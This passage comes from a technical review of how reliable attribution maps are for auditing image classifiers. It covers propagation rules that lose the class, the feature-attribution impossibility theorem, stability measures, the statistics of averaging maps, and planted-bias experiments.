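| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The built-in map hardly changed by cosine similarity, but its top patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the roughly 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps if the values within each map are all positive and close to one another. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989 but opposite rankings. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity, but its top patches overlapped more than those of every other method except attention rollout.

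An auditor should use the measure that matches the aggregation. Rank correlation is relevant if the next step averages ranks. The overlap matters more if that step counts how many top pixels fall on an artefact, as one of Pfau and colleagues' formulas does.

### Propagation rules that lose the class

Some of the methods used for aggregation fail the randomisation test for a mathematical reason. These methods pass modified scores back through a network. Under the positive-only rule of relevance propagation, which deep Taylor decomposition also uses, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any set of scores into a multiple of the same list of numbers. The map then looks the same whichever class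 the calculation starts from.

Suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that lower layer. The table shows how the relevance divides when it starts entirely at the "horse" output or entirely at the "zebra" output.

| Layers passed | Starting from "horse" | Starting from "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
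| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Negative entries can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% of its relevance straight down and −50% to the other unit, the total would stay the same, but the difference between the two explanations would double at every layer.

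In tests on 200 images per network, the later layers had little influence on the maps from deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation and the αβ-rule with its most common settings. For one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. Larger values of α and β could avoid the problem but gave noisy maps. The basic rule of relevance propagation does not have this problem, because in many networks it is equivalent to multiplying the input by its gradient. DeepLIFT also avoided it, because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT had the same problem.

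The loss is often partial. Convolutional filters connect only neighbouring positions, so information about where the relevance came from lasts longer than information about which channel. Even so, Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence in ResNet-50.

For aggregation, this error is worse than random noise because every map shares it. Averaging a thousand positive-only maps may give a sharp picture of the features the early layers respond to, such as high-contrast edges, whether or not those features affect the prediction. Clustering has the same problem. In the skin-lesion study, deep Taylor decomposition and other forms of relevance propagation may have agreed partly because of their shared convergence, so their agreement is weak support for the groups. The results of inserting frames do not depend on the maps.

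A simple check is to aggregate the maps for the same images twice, once for the class under investigation and once for another class. If the two results are nearly the same, they reflect the images and the model's early layers more than its decision.

Signed rules fail some tests too. After *Playing the Network Backward* randomised all the weights of VGG-16, maps from the ε-rule still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals. The correlation was 0.454 for an αβ-map of a vision transformer. However, the routes by which scores pass back through the network had changed about as much as one would expect between two random networks. The maps therefore kept part of their structure even though the calculation had changed, perhaps because relevance propagation multiplies by the input, which leaves traces of the picture in the map.

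### Different models with the same map

Even a map that responds properly to the weights may not show an auditor what the model uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, here relative to the average output over the baseline inputs. The second is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, and integrated gradients have both properties.

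The theorem applies when someone sees only the scores for one input and wants to know how the model behaves near it, such as whether small changes to a feature affect the output. For any such method, two models can have the same scores but behave in opposite ways near that input, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing for every possible model.

A feature can have the same score in two models that respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose the only feature is the contrast of a watermark, from 0 (absent, the baseline) to 1 (the image under study). Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.8 as the contrast goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. Model B's output stays at 0 until the contrast reaches 0.5, then rises to 0.8 at full contrast. Completeness gives the watermark a score of 0.8 in both models, but slight fading lowers only B's output. If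 a third model's output were 0.8 at contrasts of 0 and 1 but lower in between, the watermark would score zero even though the model is sensitive to slight fading.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the person asks about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include many functions made of straight pieces, as networks with ReLU units are.
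- The person makes no further assumptions about the model or its training.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a single score determines their behaviour everywhere. It also does not apply to questions about infinitely small changes if the person uses the gradient, which gives the answer by definition. Grad-CAM and LIME fall outside the theorem because their scores need not add up to a particular total, but this does not make them reliable. The theorem does not prove that trained networks behave like the worst case, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

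The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is misleading because SHAP satisfies both properties.

For dataset bias, the usual question is what happens when the artefact is removed completely, not when it fades slightly. In the one-feature example, the score measures the effect of removal exactly, because the baseline is the picture without the watermark. With several features, it may not. In the two-cue network, DeepLIFT gave the watermark a score of 0.5, although removing it alone changed nothing.

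Many maps can give more information than one. If the watermark's contrast varied across the dataset, plotting its score against its contrast would trace the model's whole curve and distinguish model A from model B. This works in the example because nothing else affects the output. In real photographs, other features vary at the same time, and an auditor would have to separate their effects. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely, changing the feature and running the model many times.

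*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Separate scores for each feature cannot represent even very simple functions that contain a group of correlated features, although scores for whole groups can. A Segment Attribution Table does not score its regions as groups in this sense, because it averages scores already computed for single pixels. To score a watermark as a group, the method would have to measure the combined effect of all the watermark's pixels.

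## Whether maps are stable, and what averaging does to their errors

Stability is how little a map changes when the image, the random seed or another irrelevant condition changes slightly. Averaging thousands of maps cancels out some of their errors, but it preserves errors that are the same in every map.

### Two measures of stability

Let g(x) be the map for image *x*, and let x′ be any image within a small distance *r* of it. Two common measures are

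Max-sensitivity = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

Local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

where the bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed the first, which is the largest change in the map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the second, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image. Max-sensitivity is never larger than the Lipschitz estimate multiplied by *r*.

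Suppose an image has one pixel, x, the model computes max(0, x − 1), and the map is the gradient. The gradient is 0 at x = 0.99 and 1 just above x = 1. At x = 0.99 with r = 0.05, the max-sensitivity is 1 and the Lipschitz estimate is 1 / 0.01 = 100, although the model's output changes by at most 0.04.

Neither measure has a natural scale, since multiplying every map by ten multiplies both by ten. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this makes scores hard to compare between methods. Finding the true maximum also takes a lot of computation. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tried only three altered copies of each image, so its scores are probably too low.

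### Running LIME again

The way an image is divided into patches partly determines how much LIME's scores vary between runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running LIME repeatedly on a ResNet-50 that sorted scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms, then correlating the patch rankings from different runs.

| Way of dividing the page | Rank correlation between runs |
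|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 |
| Boxes around text, with a 30 × 10 grid elsewhere | 0.62 |

Dividing a page into more patches makes each score less certain, because the same number of altered copies is used to estimate more scores. Agreement improved as the number of copies increased from 100 to 8,000.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for the top ten superpixels. For ten runs, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88.

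High repeatability can result from the sampling design. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME on records of network traffic. In six settings, standard LIME picked the same top features in every run. When the researchers changed the sampling so that the altered records obeyed the rules of network traffic, the average overlap between runs fell from 1 to 0.575.

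The variation between reruns of LIME also gives a noise floor for other comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a study of numerical data, found that grouping values into ranges changed LIME's scores in all six conditions. The change was larger than the variation from rerunning LIME in only two of them.

### Small changes to the image

Nishankar and colleagues added slight noise to photographs and measured max-sensitivity for 13 methods. Lower scores mean more stable maps. The table shows six of these methods on five of their eight networks.

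| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 3.18 | 1.63 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | Not applicable | 0.09 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

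Grad-CAM++ was one of the most stable methods on the convolutional network but scored about 90 times worse on ViT-B/16. A few images caused much of this. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was 18.1 but the median was only 2.0. The worst image scored 523 and accounted for about 30% of the mean. The map for a typical image was still far less stable than on ResNet-50, where the median was 0.19.

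The likely cause is a division in the Grad-CAM++ formula. Grad-CAM averages the gradients in each channel, while Grad-CAM++ weights each position by a ratio of higher-order derivatives whose denominator can come close to zero. If the denominator falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the weight doubles. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens most when every patch exchanges information with every other, as in ViT-B/16. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, and the two methods scored almost the same on it.

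Results also depend on the implementation. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main test but 0.27 in the repeat, which used different code. The researchers attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer.

Older experiments show that a map can change a lot while the model's output barely changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the tiny alteration to a photograph of a dog that would most change its gradient map. The predicted breed stayed the same and its probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map looked very different. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods they tested, and LIME was affected most.

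Some of this instability may be faithful to the model. If a model responds to background noise, a map that traces its calculation should change with the noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider such changes acceptable when the aim is to debug the model, which is close to an auditor's aim.

### A shift that the model cancels

A map can also change when the model's behaviour stays the same. If someone adds a constant to every pixel value and adjusts the first layer to subtract its effect, the new model gives the same output for each shifted image as the old one gave for the original. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2017 that most attribution methods can give different maps after simple transformations of the input like this one.

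The effect is easy to calculate for a model that multiplies two pixels by 2 and 1 and adds the results.

| | Original values | Values shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Constant in the model | 0 | −1.5 |
| Class score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradients | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.4 and 1.0 |

The gradients stay the same, but multiplying them by the input reverses the ranking of the two pixels. Each pixel's score changes by its weight times the shift, which is 1.0 for one pixel and 0.5 for the other. DeepLIFT gives the same numbers as the last row if its baseline stays at zero. If the auditor also shifts the baseline to 0.5, DeepLIFT's scores remain 0.4 and 0.5. Grad-CAM does not change, because everything after the first layer is identical.

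In this example, the shift changes the scores by the same amount in every image, so averaging cannot remove the difference. Two teams that encode pixel values differently could get different dataset-level results from equivalent models.

### Training the model again

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures seem to people. They trained each of six network types ten times, with different random seeds and training splits, and compared the resulting maps of the same pictures.

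For Grad-CAM, the average correlation between versions was 0.99 for four network types, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. The highest-scoring regions varied more. For the top 5% of pixels, two DenseNet161 versions had an average overlap of 0.41 (pixels marked in both maps divided by pixels marked in either). At that overlap, about 58% of the pixels marked in one map are also marked in the other.

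Similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. The predictions of different DenseNet161 versions correlated at 0.90 and those of ResNet152 versions at 0.91, but the ResNet152 maps were far more stable. These figures probably underestimate the effect of full retraining, because the researchers retrained only the output layers.

With LIME, some of the variation between retrained models comes from LIME itself. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the two sources with a standard formula:

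Variance of a score = variance between the models' average scores + average variance between runs on one model

An auditor who runs LIME once per model can estimate only the total. Separating the two parts takes several runs on each model.

Retraining a whole network can change the overall pattern of its explanations, not just the details. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, transformers trained on the same data distribution with three different seeds produced three different patterns of explanation, one of them inverted. The explanations came from patch decoding, which interprets each patch's internal representation, so the result may not apply to ordinary attribution maps.

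### Changing the method

Switching methods can change a map more than changing any of these conditions does. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. On one traffic dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.14 between LIME and SHAP for the same neural network. As Sarpong and Commey point out, there is no reason to expect methods that calculate different quantities to agree. A low correlation therefore does not show that either method is faulty.

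The choice of method can also change which model looks stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the networks' deeper layers and made maps before and after, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They compared the maps by the overlap of their highlighted regions and by the correlation of their scores. LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, uses a separate gradient for each location.

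| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network by overlap was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method, and that a claim about it should name the method. Their results suggest that the claim should also name the measure, because ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both methods.

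The experiment is weaker evidence about stability in the strict sense, because fine-tuning was a relevant change. It raised the networks' AUROC from about 97% to at least 99%, so the maps may have changed partly because the networks had started to use different evidence.

### Why a stable map can be wrong

Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that gives every pixel the same score for every image is useless but perfectly stable, so it has the best possible sensitivity. Attention rollout came close to this in the benchmark. It had the lowest max-sensitivity, but its maps were nearly flat, and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box only about as often as a random pixel would.

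Smoothing can make maps more stable without making them more faithful. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. In the benchmark, it had lower max-sensitivity than plain gradients on all eight networks, but a worse faithfulness estimate on six. On MaxViT-S, for example, max-sensitivity improved from 1.12 to 0.50 while the faithfulness estimate fell from 0.31 to −0.33. Yeh and colleagues had found that moderate smoothing could improve both stability and fidelity. The result therefore depends on the model, the test and the amount of smoothing.

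Telnoff and colleagues' documents show how a repeatable error can hide a shortcut. Many of the pages carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 sampled pages. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC superpixels put the code among its top five patches only five times, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. The superpixels often merged the small code with the background, and rerunning LIME with the same superpixels would not separate the two. The researchers did not remove the codes from these 15 pages, so the evidence that the model used them there comes from LIME itself and the earlier studies.

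People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a stable and reassuring map is not proof that a model is sound.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an auditor measures the attribution in one region, such as the corner where a watermark sometimes appears. For image *i*, the measured score is

aᵢ = rᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here rᵢ is the true reliance, the score a perfectly faithful map would give. The systematic error bᵢ comes from the method and recurs whenever the auditor repeats the measurement. The noise eᵢ varies randomly around zero. If the noise is independent between images, with standard deviation σ, the average over *n* images has a standard error of σ/√n. Using more images therefore reduces the noise in the average but not the average systematic error.

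Take a region that the model ignores completely. The method gives it a systematic error of 0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. The z-score is the average divided by its standard error:

z = 0.02 / (0.10 / √n)

| Images | Standard error | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 20 |

With 100 images, the finding is barely significant at the 5% level. With 10,000, the p-value is below 10⁻⁸⁰, although the model still doesn't use the region. The test correctly shows that the average attribution is not zero, but that doesn't mean the model relies on the region.

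Some ways of processing maps turn noise into systematic error. Many summaries average absolute scores, so that positive and negative values do not cancel. If a region has no reliance and no systematic error, and its noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average absolute score is

0.10 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.08

This value does not shrink as the dataset grows, and a region with twice as much noise scores 0.16. A ranking by average absolute score can therefore put noisy regions above regions that the model uses slightly. Replacing negative scores with zero has a similar effect and gives an average of about 0.04 in this example. The auditor can avoid the problem by averaging the signed scores first, but then scores of opposite sign can cancel.

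### Telling a false finding from a rare shortcut

An average of 0.02 could also come from a real shortcut. If 5% of the images have a watermark with an attribution of 0.40, and the corner scores zero on average in the rest, the overall average is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. The table compares this case with two kinds of systematic error. In one, the corner's attribution is slightly too high in every image. In the other, the method gives the watermark 0.40 because it has sharp edges, although the model doesn't use the watermark. All three cases have 10,000 images and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10.

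| | Error in every image | Error on the watermark only | Real shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Expected z-score | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Images scoring above 0.30 | About 26 | About 430 | About 430 |
| Average in a control model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The real shortcut has a lower z-score than the error that appears in every image, because the shortcut's scores are high in some images and low in others, which increases their spread. Ranking possible shortcuts by significance would therefore put the error first.

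The full distribution separates the first case from the other two. A histogram of the real shortcut would have a second, small peak near 0.40, and the auditor could look at the images in it. Relative aggregation, which averages only the images that contain the artefact, would give 0.40 directly, but the auditor must know which images those are. Neither approach can distinguish a real shortcut from an error on the watermark itself. Such an error is plausible, since *CAMEO* reports that one method consistently marked rulers because of their edges.

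A control model can separate these two cases. The auditor trains the same type of network on data in which the watermark is unrelated to the label, then makes maps of the same images with the same method and settings. If the systematic error is the same in both models, subtracting one average from the other removes it:

(r + b) − (0 + b) = r

In the example, the difference is 0.02 for the real shortcut and zero for both errors. But the systematic error may depend on the model's weights, and the control model might use the watermark slightly. Using several control models would show how much the difference varies. All the models should have the same network type, because in the benchmark a method could behave very differently on another type.

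A second attribution method can help check the first if its errors have different causes. LIME, for example, is a better check on Grad-CAM than Grad-CAM++ is, because LIME does not use gradients. Agreement between similar methods is weaker evidence. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' modified versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had rank correlations above 0.91 on three of four datasets, but both used the same rule for choosing the baseline. If two methods disagree, the auditor knows that the finding depends on the method, but not which method is right.

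Resampling shows how much of a result could be due to noise. The auditor draws many random sets of 10,000 images from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average for each set. For the error that occurs in every image, about 95% of these averages would lie between 0.018 and 0.022. This range excludes zero, so resampling the images would seem to confirm the false finding.

Averaging over more images does not reduce the variation between training runs, and measuring that variation requires retraining with new seeds. Suppose each run shifts the model's average attribution at random, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Even with 10,000 images, the average from one model then has a standard error of about 0.015, so an average of 0.02 has a z-score of only 1.3. Averaging over ten training runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.005. This variation counts as error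 when the claim is about a dataset or training procedure, but not when it is about one finished model, because the auditor then wants to know what that particular model uses.

Dataset-level results can be stable even when individual maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports that OSCAR's partial correlations changed little when the researchers retrained all three of its models with new seeds. But averaging does not remove every difference between models. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the maps from each network type's ten versions before comparing types, and agreement between types was still generally weak. This disagreement is not necessarily an error, because the network types may have used different evidence.

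An auditor who clusters maps can repeat the clustering on random subsets of images and on maps from retrained models, then check whether the same images stay together. For example, if a suspicious group has 20 images and the closest group in a second clustering contains 16 of them plus four others, the groups share 16 of 24 distinct images, an overlap of 0.67. A group that breaks up each time may be due to noise. Even a stable group could come from a systematic error, so the auditor should also cluster the control model's maps. If the same group appears there, it probably reflects the images or the attribution method rather than a shortcut that the audited model learned from the biased data.

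## Tests on models with planted biases

An audit of a real model can't show how many shortcuts it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's shortcuts. Researchers therefore plant a bias by adding an artefact to the training images of one class. They train one model on the altered dataset and a second model that does not rely on the artefact. A useful explanation method should tell the two models apart.

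A model may not rely on the planted artefact, so this needs to be checked. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the artefact to images that the model does not already assign to the target class. The share that switches to that class is the model's spurious score. They call a model biased if the score is above 0.85 for one artefact, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

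A known artefact is much easier to find than an unknown one. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can choose images with the tag, generate explanation maps for the class linked to it and check whether the maps highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, they may look at the wrong images or the wrong class, or see the tag highlighted and not realise that it matters.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

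Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis from X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then tested three kinds of explanation on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50:

- attribution maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation;
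- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept supplied by the user, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", pushes the model towards a class;
- influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on one prediction.

For the maps, they used the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

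| Question | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map reveal a known artefact? | Biased model's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map marking only the artefact | High |
| Would ordinary images raise concern? | Biased and normal models' maps of an image without the artefact | Low |
| Could the map raise a false alarm? | Biased and normal models' maps of an image with the artefact | Low |
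| Does a normal model's map mark the artefact? | Normal model's map of an image with the artefact, and the ideal map | Low |

The next table shows how closely the maps resembled the ideal map when the artefact was the tag.

| Method | Hand, biased | Hand, normal | Knee, biased | Knee, normal | Dogs, biased | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
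| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The biased models' maps marked the tag, but the normal models' maps marked it almost as clearly. For dogs, the normal models' gradient maps were even closer to the ideal than the biased models' maps. So an auditor could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the model relied on it.

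For the blurred background, the biased models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35, so the methods performed poorly even with a known artefact. This result is less certain because another table in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same comparison on hand X-rays, gives 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference.

On images without the tag, the biased and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert anyone to an unknown artefact. The scores alone are weak support for this, because maps with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 differ considerably. Two normal models trained with different seeds might differ just as much, but the paper compares its scores only with those of random images.

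Another, simpler reason to expect failure is that a map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. Grad-CAM had this problem in an experiment by Bacha and George, where a network that recognised sheep by a planted patch mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps. With only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, its results did not differ significantly between biased and normal models. Influence functions could reveal all three artefacts, but only if the user chose a test image containing the artefact and noticed that the top-ranked training images contained it too.

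### What a program can detect in a map

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for revealing a known artefact, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. They replaced the human reader with a program:

1. Train 100 biased and 100 clean models for each artefact.
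2. Make explanations with 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from one explanation whether it came from a biased model.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models.

Guessing gives 50%. The method is based on a result from information theory. If B and C are the distributions of explanations from biased and clean models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

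Loss = 1 − JS(B, C)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because their classifiers were often not good enough for the loss to give a reliable estimate.

The tests used two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the planted bias. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

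| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

For the 3D shapes, the maps identified biased models at least 98% of the time even on images that lacked the artefact and belonged to other classes. People would see no obvious sign of bias in these maps.

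The two papers reach different conclusions largely because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a practitioner could find the artefact, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any information about it. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 140 models with known answers, all involving the same artefact. A real auditor has no such examples, and the experiment does not show that a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on squares.

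The classifier may also have detected exposure to the artefact rather than reliance on it, because the clean models were trained on a dataset without the artefact. A better control would be a model trained on images in which the artefact is equally common in every class.

### A watermark that carries no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the biased version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the third version none did. The biased models had an AUROC of 92% on similarly biased test images but 79% on balanced ones, so they had learned to rely on the watermark.

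The researchers divided the average absolute attribution score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, this ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for images without it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the training data was biased or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's scores were highest in models trained on images without watermarks.

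Visually striking features therefore seem to get high scores whether or not they are shortcuts. The researchers also reversed the pixel code so that dark pixels had high values, which did not change how the pictures looked. Two methods then gave the watermark area lower scores with the watermark than without it.

Some of the attribution may still have been faithful. A balanced model might use the watermark to correct for the brightening of the fur underneath, which is not a shortcut. Models trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected their output. The study used one type of network and default settings, and the biased models relied only partly on the watermark. Despite these limits, a highlighted watermark was very weak evidence of a shortcut.

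Clark and colleagues also planted a bias that wasn't confined to one part of the image, by making many animal pictures darker and many vehicle pictures lighter. The biased models' AUROC fell from 97% to 64% on test images without this link between lightness and class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more weight in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the model had been trained.

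### Finding the cause and measuring the degree

Comparisons with an unbiased model work better when the artefact's position is known and the biased model relies on it strongly. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a ball pasted into every cat picture in the training set. One network, EfficientNet, was 99% accurate on test pictures when the cat pictures included the ball, but only 74% accurate when they didn't. Across two network types and four attribution methods, the average share of the attribution map's score near the ball was about 5–10% in unbiased networks and 30–80% in biased ones.

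The dog maps were misleading. Most of the score fell on the dog, as in the unbiased networks, which suggested that the biased networks recognised dogs by their appearance. To check this, the researchers ran a deletion test that replaced the highest-scoring regions with random pixels. The table gives the average fall in EfficientNet's output, so a high value means the map marks regions that strongly affect the network's output.

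| Network | Cats, relevance propagation | Dogs, relevance propagation | Cats, integrated gradients | Dogs, integrated gradients | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Replacing the dog's pixels had no effect on the biased network. It had probably learned to output "cat" if there was a ball and "dog" otherwise, and replacing the dog's pixels does not add a ball. The unbiased network showed the opposite pattern and relied mainly on dog features, so a low value for one class does not by itself indicate bias.

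*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* tested whether explanations reveal both the cause and degree of a bias. The researchers trained five models to tell doctors from nurses, varying the share of men among the doctors and giving the nurses the opposite mix. For each model, they counted how many of 200 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face, hair or other features associated with gender. They also used TCAV to compare the effects of the concepts "man" and "woman".

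| Men : women among doctors | Accuracy gap between groups (points) | Maps suggesting gender bias | TCAV difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0 : 1 | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The share of suspicious maps was almost useless for measuring the bias, since it was 16% for the balanced model and at most 20% for the others. TCAV clearly distinguished the balanced model from the others but ranked the others poorly. Both methods also required the researchers to name the possible cause first. When they planted gender and jersey-colour biases together in a model that distinguished basketball players from volleyball players, most maps highlighted the clothing, which made the effect of gender hard to estimate.

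*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports better results for measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut. It varied the strength of a planted shortcut in 11 steps and averaged the absolute attribution to genuine concepts. This average fell as the models relied more on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. The measure uses genuine features, so nobody has to outline the artefact, but an auditor with one finished model has no such series of models to compare it with.

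### Whether people notice the bias

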